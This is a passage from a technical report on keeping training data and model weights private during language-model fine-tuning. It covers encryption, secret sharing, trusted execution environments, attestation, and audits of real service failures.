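However, each participant receives real layers of the model, containing about 3.5 billion of its 7 billion weights. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee for the model. They argue that the stand-in is weak on its own, which is true before training. After training, the stand-in scored 86.0% on the language-understanding tests, while the full model with the new layers scored 80.4%. For those tasks, the participants would have no reason to go back to the model's owner. On question answering, the full model still did much better, scoring 59.4% against the stand-in's 42.6%.

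### How homomorphic encryption works

With homomorphic encryption, a host can calculate with numbers that it can't read. A toy version shows the idea. The data owner picks a secret key, say 1,001. To encrypt a number, it adds a random multiple of the key:

- 5 becomes 5 + 37 × 1,001 = 37,042
- 7 becomes 7 + 52 × 1,001 = 52,059

The host adds the encrypted numbers and gets 89,101. The data owner divides this by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 12, which is the sum of 5 and 7. The host never learns the 5, the 7 or the 12.

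The host can also multiply encrypted numbers by weights it knows. If the weights are 3 and 2, it calculates 3 × 37,042 + 2 × 52,059 = 215,244. The remainder after division by 1,001 is 29, which is 3 × 5 + 2 × 7. Weighted sums like this make up most of a language model's computation.

The toy version isn't secure, because anyone who knew both original numbers could work out the key. Real schemes add a small random error to each encrypted number. These errors grow with every calculation, especially multiplication, and if they grow too large, the data owner can no longer decrypt the result. The host can refresh the numbers to reduce the errors, but this is slow. The encrypted numbers are also far larger than the originals, and the host has to approximate functions other than addition and multiplication.

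### Training an adapter on encrypted activations

Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, designed a protocol that uses the encryption only for the part it does best. They work at Zama, a company that develops this kind of encryption. The base model is public and the host holds its weights in readable form. The data owner keeps its records and the adapter. For a layer with weights W and adapter matrices B and A, a training step goes like this:

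1. The data owner encrypts the layer's input x and sends it to the host.
2. The host multiplies the encrypted input by W and returns the result, still encrypted.
3. The data owner decrypts Wx, adds the adapter's contribution BAx and carries out the operations that suit encryption badly. It then moves on to the next layer.
4. On the way back, the data owner encrypts the gradients, and the host multiplies these by the base weights too.
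5. The data owner updates B and A on its own machine.

The host does the large multiplications without learning the text, the gradients or the adapter. The data owner needs little computing power, but it has to stay connected throughout, because every layer requires an exchange in each direction. The design assumes an honest-but-curious host. A cheating host could return wrong products, and the encryption alone would not reveal this.

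Frery and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights. They measured how well the model learns by training with numbers rounded as the encryption requires. Zama's software documentation page *Encrypted fine-tuning* recommends spreading the encrypted work over several machines for GPT-2 and anything larger. However, a data owner could probably train a model as small as Llama-3.2-1B on its own computer and have no host to hide anything from. Encryption would be more useful for models too large for the data owner's hardware, but it would also be slower for them.

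The protocol would not protect a closed model. A third-party host would have the weights in readable form. If the model owner were the host, the data owner could work out the weights, since it knows every x it sends and decrypts every Wx it gets back. For example, if it sends x = (1, 0, 0, …), the decrypted result is the first column of W, and it can get the other columns the same way.

The data owner could work out W while following the protocol. Each token in its training data gives it another pair of x and Wx, and 4,096 independent pairs, from less than ten pages of text, are enough to solve for a matrix with 4,096 columns. Rounding would make the copy slightly inaccurate. Researchers who attacked commercial models through their interfaces could recover only the last layer, because they saw only the combined result of all the layers. In this protocol, the data owner sees each layer's input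 and output separately, so it could recover all the weights that the host applies.

### Splitting each number into shares

Secure multi-party computation can hide the records and the weights at the same time. A common form of it, secret sharing, splits each secret number into random-looking parts and gives one part to each machine. Suppose that two machines count from 0 to 999 and then start again at 0, so that 1,012 becomes 12. The data owner and the model owner each split a secret:

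| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data owner's 12 | 851 | 161 | 1,012, which becomes 12 |
| The model owner's 30 | 417 | 613 | 1,030, which becomes 30 |
| Sum | 268 | 774 | 1,042, which becomes 42 |

Each machine adds its own two shares without communicating with the other, and the two results combine to give 42. Neither machine's shares reveal anything on their own, because the first share is a random number and the second depends on it.

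Multiplying two secrets takes more work. The machines need shares of three helper numbers that someone prepared in advance, say a = 5, b = 7 and their product 35. Neither machine knows a or b. The machines jointly reveal 12 − 5 = 7 and 30 − 7 = 23, which give nothing away as long as a and b stay secret. The product is then

35 + (7 × 7) + (23 × 5) + (7 × 23) = 360

which is 12 × 30. The machines know 7 and 23 and hold shares of everything else, so each can calculate its own share of the answer. But every multiplication of two secrets uses up fresh helper numbers and requires the machines to exchange messages. Functions such as exponentials and logarithms take many such exchanges.

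For a whole language model, this adds up to an enormous amount of traffic. In *SecP-Tuning*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have mostly used secure multi-party computation to run finished language models, not to fine-tune them. They estimate that, with this technique, one step of ordinary fine-tuning on 512-token texts takes about ten minutes and moves 970 gigabytes over a local network for RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with 24 layers. A thousand steps would take about a week and move nearly a million gigabytes. The backward pass and the weight updates account for 73% of the time, so *SecP-Tuning* avoids them by tuning a prompt with a method that doesn't need gradients.

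*PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) uses an already trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to turn each record into a list of numbers called features. It then protects the features and trains only a small network on them, leaving the transformer unchanged. This makes it possible to compare secret sharing with homomorphic encryption on the same task, and secret sharing was much faster.

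*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in the Training Phase* (Ma, 2025), a master's thesis that uses the same approach and the same two software libraries, details the computing resources required. Ma trained a single layer with fewer than 24,000 weights to sort 20,895 photographs of clothes into 46 categories. CLIP, an OpenAI model that handles images and text, supplied 512 features per photograph. All the runs in the table made 20 passes over the data.

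| Method | Time | Ordinary training | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing, everything hidden | 3.42 hours | 1.2 seconds | 64 gigabytes |
| Secret sharing, labels visible | 1.17 hours | 1.2 seconds | 64 gigabytes |
| Homomorphic encryption, labels and predictions visible | 66.4 hours | 29 seconds | 156 gigabytes (estimated) |

The two methods ran on different hardware and with different training software, so their times aren't directly comparable. Ma used two of Amazon's smallest rented machines for secret sharing, and better ones would reduce the time. Still, hiding everything made training about 10,000 times slower. Accuracy barely changed, at 61.20% with secret sharing and 61.18% without. Using a simpler measure of error cut the fully hidden run to 1.37 hours and 14 gigabytes, but accuracy fell to 57.0%.

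The software protects only against machines that follow the protocol, which Ma considered sufficient because a single company would run the whole system. It also assumes that the two machines do not pool their shares. In the experiment, Amazon hosted both, so anyone who could read both machines' memory could have reassembled the features. A bank that wants protection from its cloud company would have to put the machines under separate control, for example by running one itself.

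CLIP also processed the photographs in readable form, before any protection began. Ma assumes the company already has permission to run customers' images through its model and only needs to keep its engineers from seeing the features during training. This approach would suit a software company that already handles its customers' files. A hospital that must not show its letters to an outside host would have to run the transformer itself.

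### What the results still reveal

Even perfect encryption doesn't protect information that the protocol reveals on purpose. *VeilTune* describes an attack on three protocols designed to hide the model owner's model: PrivTuner (based on homomorphic encryption), SecP-Tuning, and a protocol based on split learning. In each one, the data owner sees some results for its own inputs during training. It collects these and uses them to train a copy of the model owner's secret, which is an adapter.

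The split protocol reveals whole lists of activations, while the other two reveal only the scores for the possible answers. Revealing less makes each result less useful to the data owner, but every result that depends on the adapter still helps the data owner copy it. This is also distillation, but the data owner can do it before training finishes. A model owner who chooses one of these protocols should also limit how many inputs the data owner can submit and check which intermediate results the data owner receives.

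### Which requirements each method meets

The table applies the four requirements of Frikha and colleagues to the training itself. None of these methods stops a finished model from repeating what it has memorised.

| Method | Model stays secret | Data stays secret | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning | Partly; the data owner gets a stand-in and some real layers | Yes during training, apart from what the returned layers reveal; no for later queries | From almost no loss to a large one | Low |
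| Split fine-tuning | Partly; the data owner gets the outer layers | No; activations and gradients reveal text | Same as ordinary training | Moderate traffic |
| Federated fine-tuning | No; every participant has the model | Partly; updates can reveal text | Close to ordinary training if the participants' data is similar | Low, but participants need suitable hardware |
| LoRA with homomorphic encryption | No; built for public models | Yes | Probably close to ordinary training | High; larger models need several machines |
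| PriFT | Not tested for a secret transformer | Features yes, original records no | Same as ordinary training of the small network | Acceptable for a small network |
| Secret sharing for the whole model | Yes, apart from what the results reveal | Yes, if the machines don't pool their shares | Close to ordinary training | Very high |

Only secret sharing for the whole model protects both secrets reasonably well, and it is among the slowest methods. Secret sharing is already fast enough for a data owner that needs a simple classifier, such as one that flags suspicious transactions, if the owner computes the features on its own machines and uses secret sharing only to train the last layer. For a model that writes text, all the faster methods require at least one side to accept a leak. Offsite-tuning is the best of these for a data owner that cares mainly about its training records, if the model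 owner is willing to hand over a large part of its model.

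## How does a trusted execution environment keep a fine-tuning job from view?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the machine that the hardware closes off from the host's own software. Training inside it runs on readable records and weights, so it avoids the slow calculations that homomorphic encryption and secret sharing require. The owners of the model and the data still have to trust the chip makers and the program that runs inside, but not the company that operates the machine.

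### What the hardware guarantees

A TEE is meant to stop outsiders from reading the data during processing, altering the data, or altering the program. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the Substack writer elsiejang1, lists these as a TEE's three core guarantees. In a fine-tuning job, the TEE protects the records, weights and gradients from being read. It also prevents the host from changing a bank's fraud labels or adding a backdoor to the training program.

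Remote attestation lets the owners check that the TEE is real and running the right software. The hardware also has to switch off debugging tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that someone could otherwise use breakpoints and traces to monitor or change the program.

No TEE can guarantee that the job will finish, since the host can always cut the power. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that Nvidia's design does not cover such attacks or "sophisticated physical attacks". The design is supposed to withstand basic physical attacks, such as attaching a recording device to the wires between chips.

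Early TEEs were small. Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, protects an "enclave" within a single program. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) attributes SGX's slow adoption to difficult programming, poor compatibility with existing software and loss of speed. A fine-tuning job fits poorly in such an enclave because it depends on a lot of software, including an operating system, a training library and drivers for the GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic).

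Newer processors protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud companies run many of these on each physical machine under a control program called the hypervisor, which can normally read all of their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, both from the early 2020s, prevent this. Customers can move existing training software into such a confidential virtual machine without rewriting it.

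The disadvantage is that the protected area now contains far more code, and a flaw in any of it could expose the data. Some companies try to reduce the amount of code. In October 2026 Tinfoil, a company that rents out confidential machines, described replacing about a million lines of general-purpose boot firmware with 300 lines written for its own hardware.

The GPU needs protection as well as the CPU, because someone who could read the GPU's memory could copy the weights. Nvidia's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first GPU with a confidential mode. Nvidia shipped the feature in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, also has the mode.

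According to elsiejang1, Nvidia appeared to be the only supplier to the big American AI companies whose chips had this built in; Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium did not. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which the protected CPU treats an ordinary accelerator as an extension of itself, but elsiejang1 notes that they don't consider it completely secure.

### One job from start to finish

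Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a vendor's closed model on its discharge letters, using a cloud company's machines. The hospital won't show the letters to the vendor or the cloud company, and the vendor won't show the weights to anyone. The job could go like this:

1. The hospital and the vendor agree on a disk image, a file containing the operating system, the training program and its settings.
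2. The hospital encrypts the letters and the vendor encrypts the weights. Both upload the results to the cloud company's storage but keep their keys.
3. The cloud company starts the image as a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware measures the software as it loads.
4. The CPU and the GPUs sign reports that describe their state.
5. The hospital and the vendor each check the reports and send their keys to the virtual machine.
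6. The training program decrypts the letters and the weights inside the TEE and trains an adapter.
7. It encrypts the adapter under a key that the owners agreed on beforehand and writes it to storage.
8. The cloud company shuts the virtual machine down, and the hardware destroys the temporary keys that protected its memory.

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar process for running a vendor's finished model at a customer's site. Fine-tuning mainly adds the need to protect the training data and the resulting model.

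The cloud company stores and moves everything in this process, but it only has encrypted copies. If it changes the image in step 3, the measurement changes too, and the owners don't release their keys.

### How the machine shows what it has loaded

A measurement is a short number that identifies the software. The hardware computes it with a hash function, which can take a file of any size as input. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number.

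The machine loads several components in turn, so a typical design combines their fingerprints in a chain:

new measurement = H(old measurement, H(next component))

The firmware is measured first, then the core of the operating system, then the rest of the image. The final value depends on every component and their order. An owner who has the same image can calculate the expected value independently and compare it with the measured one.

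On an Intel machine, the processor's TDX software produces a report containing the measurements when the virtual machine requests one. A separate enclave on the host signs the report with a key that Intel has certified. The owner checks the signature against Intel's certificates. The cloud company can't forge the signature because it doesn't have the key.

The GPU has its own identity key, which Nvidia burns into the chip during manufacturing. Schambach and colleagues describe how software checks it:

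1. The checker sends the GPU a random number.
2. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number and its measurements. The random number shows that the report is new, so the host can't replay one from before it tampered with the machine.
3. The checker follows the chain of certificates from the signing key to Nvidia and makes sure that Nvidia hasn't revoked any of them.
4. It downloads Nvidia's list of correct measurements for that driver and firmware, and compares each one.

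On the test machine, checking an Intel virtual machine and one H200 (a Hopper GPU) took about 1.2 seconds. The checker ran on the same machine, so a real check over a network would take somewhat longer.

The CPU and the GPU also need to agree on a shared key over a connection that the host can watch, so they use Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In a toy version, the numbers 5 and 23 are public. The CPU secretly picks 7, calculates 5⁷ and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 17. The GPU secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The CPU then calculates 10⁷ and the GPU calculates 17³, and both get a remainder of 14, which is their shared secret. The host has seen 17 and 10 but not 14, and when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, it has no practical way to work out the secret.

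This exchange alone doesn't verify who is at the other end, so a host could pretend to be the GPU. The GPU's certified identity prevents that. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that programs may run on the GPU only after the attestation succeeds.

### How each owner sets its own conditions

Before sending its dataset key, the hospital needs to know that the encryption key it was given belongs to the TEE that produced the report. Otherwise, a dishonest host could pass on a genuine report but replace the TEE's encryption key with its own. To prevent this, the virtual machine creates a public key for locking data and a private key for unlocking it at startup. It puts a fingerprint of the public key into the report before the hardware signs it. The hospital then locks its dataset key with that public key, and only the virtual machine that produced the report can unlock it.

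The hospital and the vendor don't have to agree on everything, because either can stop the job by withholding its key. Their conditions might look like this:

| | Hospital's conditions | Vendor's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Genuine chips, current firmware, confidential mode on | The same |
| Program | Never writes out letters or text derived from them | Never writes out base weights or merged weights |
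| Input | The base model has the agreed fingerprint | The job trains an adapter of the agreed size |
| Output | The vendor can't open the adapter alone | The hospital can't open the adapter alone |

The conditions also have to cover the program's settings. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a design in which a machine that runs the right image with different settings gets the encrypted weights but no key. This matters for fine-tuning because one setting can make a harmless program save merged weights or print training examples to a log.

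Nvidia's GPUs also have a developer mode, which keeps the encryption on but lets programmers read the performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that these counters could help someone infer what the GPU is doing. The normal confidential mode disables them. Both owners should refuse to send keys to a GPU in developer mode.

The last row of the table needs a key that neither owner has alone, and each can contribute half. Suppose the hospital's half is 1011 and the vendor's is 0110. The program compares them digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. As with the shares in secret sharing, one half alone reveals nothing about the key. Real keys usually have 256 digits.

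The adapter can then run only in another TEE that both owners have approved. This suits the hospital, which doesn't want the vendor extracting letters from the adapter, and the vendor, which doesn't want the hospital studying the layout of its model. Because both must approve the TEE, either can later stop the model from working, so the contract should say when they may do that.

In Nvidia's design, the vendor builds and signs the program image, and the data owner controls which inputs, outputs and usage data the system allows. If the hospital can't inspect the vendor's program, it can confirm that the right program is running but not what it does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a data owner in this position has to trust the model owner as well as the host.

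The hospital could reduce this risk by running the vendor's program inside a second barrier, such as a small open-source program that has no network access and releases only one file of a fixed format and size. A hostile vendor could still train the adapter to encode parts of the letters, which is another reason for the hospital to keep half of the output key.

Outside parties have already worked with secret weights in this way, though for auditing rather than training. In June 2026, Tinfoil described how the think tank Pour Demain used Tinfoil's machines to examine the internals of a 744-billion-parameter model without seeing its weights.

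A fine-tuning program also can't follow the strictest published rules for protecting model weights, because it has to output new ones. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND recommended that, for especially dangerous models, the code inside a TEE should release only the model's answers and never any weights. Keeping the adapter inside TEEs at all times comes closest to meeting this rule.

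### What is encrypted along the way

The letters pass through several parts of the machine during training, and the protection differs from one to the next.

**The CPU and main memory.** The letters are unencrypted in the CPU's registers and caches, the small stores on the chip itself, but the hardware blocks other software from reading them there. When data moves out to main memory, the CPU encrypts it with a temporary key that the host can't read, so anyone reading the memory chips directly would get only encrypted data.

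On an ordinary machine, the GPU fetches data straight from main memory. A confidential virtual machine blocks outside devices from its memory by default, so Nvidia's driver sets aside an unprotected area called a bounce buffer. The driver encrypts each batch of training data and puts it in the buffer. The GPU then copies the batch, decrypts it and stores it in its own protected memory. The host can read the buffer, but the training data in it is encrypted.

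The encryption method, AES-GCM, also detects tampering. Each message has a tag calculated from its contents and the secret key, so if the host changes anything, the tag no longer matches and the GPU rejects the message. Both ends also count the messages and mix the count into the encryption. Without this, a host could record an encrypted batch and resend it. The model could then be trained on one patient's letter fifty times and memorise it much more thoroughly.

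According to elsiejang1, the H100 GPU relies on access control rather than encryption to keep the host out of its memory while it works. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, so tapping it is much harder than tapping a cable.

The host also loses its usual maintenance routes into the GPU. Most servers have a small management processor that lets technicians control the whole machine, even when the main system is off. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in confidential mode, the GPU reports only basic information about its own health to this processor and turns off the standard interface for debugging chips.

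**Links between GPUs.** Large models don't fit on one GPU, so the training software spreads them over several. These GPUs exchange activations and gradients throughout each training step over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs differ most in how they handle this traffic.

Hopper has an eight-GPU mode called Protected PCIe, which gives all eight GPUs and the switches between them to a single virtual machine. It encrypts traffic to and from the CPU but not the NVLink traffic between the GPUs. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer asked whether a physical attack could expose the NVLink traffic. The respondent confirmed that it could, but argued that NVLink is proprietary and that equipment for reading it would be hard to get. That difficulty is more likely to stop a dishonest technician than an intelligence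 service.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink with dedicated hardware, but customers had to wait for the feature. In August 2025 Nvidia's release notes (2025) limited confidential mode on Blackwell to one GPU per virtual machine. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight B200s worked together with a newer driver. By mid-2026 Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed support for NVLink encryption across up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs.

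| Location | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU registers and caches | Readable, but closed to the host | Same |
| Main memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Same |
| CPU–GPU link | Encrypted, using bounce buffers | Same; direct encryption planned |
| GPU memory | Closed to the host, not encrypted (H100) | Closed to the host |
| Links between GPUs in one machine | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Network between machines | Outside the GPU's protection | Same |

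The "direct encryption" in the table would let a Blackwell GPU read the virtual machine's memory over an encrypted link, without bounce buffers. It needs support from both the CPU and the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur described it as a future option in 2025, and in June 2026 Schambach and colleagues wrote that Nvidia did not yet support Intel's or AMD's version.

Even when the contents are encrypted, the host can see how much data moves and when. elsiejang1 adds that some control messages between the CPU and GPU also remain readable on the H100. From these traces, a host could probably estimate the dataset's size and the number of training steps, but not read the letters.

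### Jobs that need more than one machine

Nvidia's confidential modes on Hopper and Blackwell cover at most eight GPUs in one virtual machine, so a larger job has to use several virtual machines and send gradients between them over the network. The training software can encrypt this traffic before it leaves each virtual machine. Each machine should also check the others' attestation reports before sending any gradients, because otherwise the host could add a machine of its own to the group and receive the gradients directly.

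Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, is designed to remove the eight-GPU limit. Its NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and VentureBeat reported at launch that the system encrypts every connection between them. When it introduced Tinfoil Containers in March, Tinfoil (2026) looked forward to TEEs that cover several machines and expected them to be useful for large-scale private training.

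CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, made the NVL72 available in October (Patrizio, 2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*). AWS followed on December 1 (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*).

It is much less clear whether customers can already use the confidential mode across a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises it, and in June GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* named CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure, but not AWS, among the cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists only Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as validated for its confidential container system. A customer who rents a Vera Rubin rack therefore shouldn't assume the confidential mode comes with it, and should ask for an attestation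 report covering every machine in the job.

Most fine-tuning doesn't need a rack. Eight H200s together have 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of memory. A model with 744 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 744 gigabytes and leaves 384 for the adapter, activations and gradients. Full fine-tuning of the same model wouldn't fit, because it also needs to store a gradient, and usually other values, for every weight.

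### Silo

Workshop Labs, a startup that fine-tunes open-weight models on its customers' private data, has built a working service of this kind. Its system, Silo, runs on Tinfoil's machines. It trains each customer's adapter on a single eight-GPU machine and then serves many customers' private adapters. Tinfoil says the training data enters the TEE encrypted, fine-tuning happens inside, and the resulting weights never leave. This is meant to prevent both Tinfoil and Workshop Labs from seeing the data.

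Shutting out Workshop Labs is harder than shutting out the cloud company, because Workshop Labs writes the software. Cloud companies' confidential machines usually let the customer's administrators log in, which would let Workshop Labs' staff open a training job and read the data. Tinfoil's machines don't allow remote logins. Workshop Labs specifies its program in advance by its exact fingerprint, and the attestation covers both the program and the model weights. When a user connects, Tinfoil's software checks the attestation report and refuses the connection if anything doesn't match. A public log of approved versions lets users see when the program changes.

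The base model is public, so Silo only has to protect users' secrets and doesn't need the split key from the hospital example. It gives each user a separate key. Someone who copies the disk can't read the datasets or adapters stored on it, and one user's key doesn't open another's files.

Serving many adapters on one machine is practical because the base model stays the same. The machine loads the base weights W once. For customer number i, each adapted layer calculates

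Wx + BᵢAᵢx

with that customer's own small matrices Bᵢ and Aᵢ. If each adapter takes up 35 megabytes, as in the GPT-3 example, a thousand of them need 35 gigabytes, while a thousand merged copies of GPT-3 would need 350,000.

This sharing weakens confidentiality. The hardware separates the TEE from the host, but only the serving program separates customers who share a virtual machine, and a bug in it could apply the wrong adapter or mix up two customers' prompts. Separate keys limit the damage if the program unlocks each adapter only while its owner is using it. A customer with especially sensitive records might prefer to pay for its own machine.

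Customers also depend on Workshop Labs and Tinfoil staying in business, because the tuned weights remain inside the trusted execution environment. OpenAI's fine-tuning service creates a similar dependence, but a Silo customer could train a new adapter on the same public base model elsewhere.

Tinfoil offers machines with eight H200s or eight B200s, and only the B200s encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs. A customer worried about physical access to the machine would want to know which kind will run its job.

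### EnclaveX

Researchers at TU Dresden and the companies Scontain and STACKIT Cloud designed EnclaveX on the assumption that an administrator can get inside the virtual machine. Many companies manage their programs with Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across large groups of machines. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running program's environment with a single standard command. Memory encryption doesn't keep the data from the administrator, who is then working inside the TEE with full rights.

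Schambach and colleagues respond by giving secrets to the training program alone and not to the whole virtual machine. A separate service, which runs in its own TEE, holds the keys. A job goes like this:

1. The data owner checks the key service's attestation report, then gives it the keys and a policy that lists the approved software.
2. The virtual machine starts, and the hardware measures its operating system. This includes a small added component, the measuring module.
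3. The virtual machine sends reports on itself and its GPUs to the key service. If they match the policy, the service gives the measuring module a signing key and records that this virtual machine has checked in, so the host can't start a second copy under the same identity.
4. The measuring module takes a fingerprint of the training program, signs it and sends it to the key service.
5. If the fingerprint matches, the key service sends the decryption keys to the program.

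The modified operating system also disables the functions that copy a program's memory to a file, so an administrator who gains access can see that the program is running but shouldn't be able to obtain its keys or data.

With a key service, the data owner doesn't have to be online when a job starts, which is useful for jobs that restart at night. But the owner has to trust one more program with all its keys.

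Protection against administrators is weaker than protection against the host. In the tested version, the program's memory has no further encryption inside the virtual machine, so its safety depends on the operating system there enforcing the rules. An administrator who found a flaw in that operating system could read the letters. Silo allows no logins, which is simpler and probably safer, but some companies need administrators who can repair a failing job.

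The experiments also cover less than the design. Schambach and colleagues tested EnclaveX by running a finished Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights and did no fine-tuning. Their Intel machine was a pre-production model whose signature the standard software couldn't verify, so they skipped that check. They also installed the measuring module's signing key by hand and skipped some GPU measurements that their software didn't recognise. The individual parts worked, but the experiments did not show the full chain of checks working on ordinary commercial hardware.

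Confidential AI had a related problem with its own version of Kubernetes. A measurement taken at startup can't include programs that start later, so two different programs on the same machine produce identical reports. If the key service relied only on these reports, any program on the machine could request another's keys. Like EnclaveX, Confidential AI's system therefore identifies each program separately, and it doesn't rely on what Kubernetes' central control software reports about them. Nvidia's documentation now warns that protecting such programs depends on keeping that control software separate and enforcing a policy on what may run.

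### What the hardware can't prevent

A TEE protects a program whether or not that program leaks data. If the training program prints every hundredth letter to an unencrypted log, the hardware won't prevent it, and the attestation report will correctly show that the approved program is running. The same is true if a vendor's program deliberately hides letters in its error messages. Someone therefore has to read the code before the owners approve its fingerprint, and the owners have to approve a new fingerprint after every update.

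The hardware can fail too. Researchers have broken several generations of TEEs, some with cheap equipment attached to the memory. Owners who rely on a TEE are trusting both Nvidia and either Intel or AMD to have built the chips correctly and kept their signing keys safe.

The finished model can still repeat what it has memorised to anyone allowed to query it. A TEE can help indirectly, because the program inside can run differentially private training and the owners can make its settings part of the approved image. The hospital would then know that the job used the agreed ε without relying on the host or the vendor. The program could also try to extract planted canaries from the adapter before release, and withhold the adapter if it leaks too many.

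## How can each party check what ran inside?

Remote attestation shows which program is running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), but someone still has to read the code to know whether that program is safe. A hospital also has to be sure that the program handling its letters was built from the same code.

The hospital may also want to know whether the host trained on the agreed data with the agreed settings. Some methods can check this even when the training happens outside a TEE.

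### Who reads the code

A vendor can publish its source code, pay an outside auditor to read it, or let the customer's engineers read it under a confidentiality agreement. Nvidia sells the hardware that makes attestation possible, but its *Trust & Threat Model* advises that high-assurance systems may also need a source review or a third-party audit.

Publishing the code is the most open option. Tinfoil (2025) puts all the code for its environment on GitHub and tries to keep it simple enough to audit. The owner of a closed model may not want to publish its training program, because the code reveals the number and size of the model's layers. The owner could instead show the code to a hospital under a confidentiality agreement, but few hospitals employ people who can find a hidden leak in someone else's training code. An auditor can check the code for them, though the audit covers only the version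 the auditor read.

Someone competent also has to review the published code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes several recent failures at companies that run language models for customers inside TEEs. One of these companies, NEAR AI, runs its models with an open-source program called SGLang. One of SGLang's administrative functions, which updates a model's weights, can execute code contained in the data it receives. The function is supposed to require a password, but NEAR AI's public configuration files never set one. Between November 6 and 8, 2026, an attacker got past NEAR AI's proxy, the program that screens outside requests, reached one of SGLang's administrative functions and ran malicious code.

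A company called teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI release since July. In August it pointed out the missing password, and in September it noted that the proxy was the only protection against outside access to these functions. It missed the flaw in the proxy and the fact that the function could run code. A fine-tuning service probably has more functions of this kind than a chat service, because its purpose is to change weights.

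Venice, which resells access to models in TEEs, left the key for encrypting each answer outside the encrypted part of the request, so anyone who controlled Venice's servers could swap in their own key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews of this code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem. The only professional audit Miller found of the software behind these services was a 2025 review of dstack, a component used by NEAR AI and a third company, Phala. None of the providers Miller knew of had a bug bounty that covered this software.

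Phala had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's data protection, and an attacker broke into Phala's monitoring dashboard and reached that server. Attestation can reveal a setting like this, but it protects the data only if the customer's software checks for the setting and refuses to connect when it is on.

### From source code to running program

A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs, and attestation measures the translated version. A dishonest vendor could therefore show an auditor clean source code and compile something else.

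An auditor can compile the source and compare fingerprints, but this check is reliable only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who follows the same instructions gets an identical file. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler may record the time or the name of a folder. The fingerprints then don't match, and the auditor can't tell whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or a backdoor. A reproducible build removes these differences by fixing the version of every tool and library and standardising details such as dates. The auditor can then read the source, build it and give the hospital the resulting fingerprint to compare with the attestation report.

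The base model needs a similar check. Tinfoil (2026) has a tool called Modelwrap that downloads a particular version of a public model, arranges the files in a standard way and computes a single fingerprint for all the weights. It uses a Merkle tree, which combines many small fingerprints into one. With four blocks of data, a simple version would be

root = H( H(H(block 1), H(block 2)), H(H(block 3), H(block 4)) )

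where H is the hash function. Changing any block changes the root. The machine can also check each block as it reads it, without first going through hundreds of gigabytes. Anyone can run Modelwrap and compare the result with the one Tinfoil publishes. A match shows that the job starts from the same weights that everyone else can download. It wouldn't reveal a dishonest supplier that had prepared those weights to leak training data.

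### Public logs of every release

A provider could show auditors its normal software but run a special version for one bank. The bank won't notice if its own software accepts anything the provider has signed.

A transparency log makes this much harder. The provider adds the fingerprint of every release to a public list, and customers' software won't connect to a machine whose fingerprint isn't on it. The list is append-only, and each new state depends on all the earlier entries, so nobody can quietly delete or rewrite one. The provider can still release a malicious version, but doing so leaves a permanent public record. *OpenPcc* (2026) includes an open-source prototype with verifiable software logs that runs on Intel processors and Nvidia H100s, so a provider doesn't need custom chips.

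Logs suit chat services better than fine-tuning. A chat customer who learns of a bad release the next day may have exposed a day's conversations, while a fine-tuning customer may have exposed its entire dataset in one job. A data owner with very sensitive records should approve each fingerprint before sending its key and treat the log as a backup.

### What providers publish

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for a phone, and Meta's Private Processing does the same for WhatsApp messages. Both have had more outside scrutiny than most TEE products, though neither is a fine-tuning service.

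By late 2025, Apple had released the source code of some security-critical components and given researchers an environment for examining the system. Its builds were not fully reproducible, so outsiders couldn't confirm that the published code matched the software in production. Meta had two detailed outside audit reports. One auditor, the security company Trail of Bits, rated Meta's lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem, because changing a single instruction could be enough to add a backdoor. Meta later made partial progress on this. Trail of Bits also found that WhatsApp's software would accept old attestation reports, a flaw Meta fixed.

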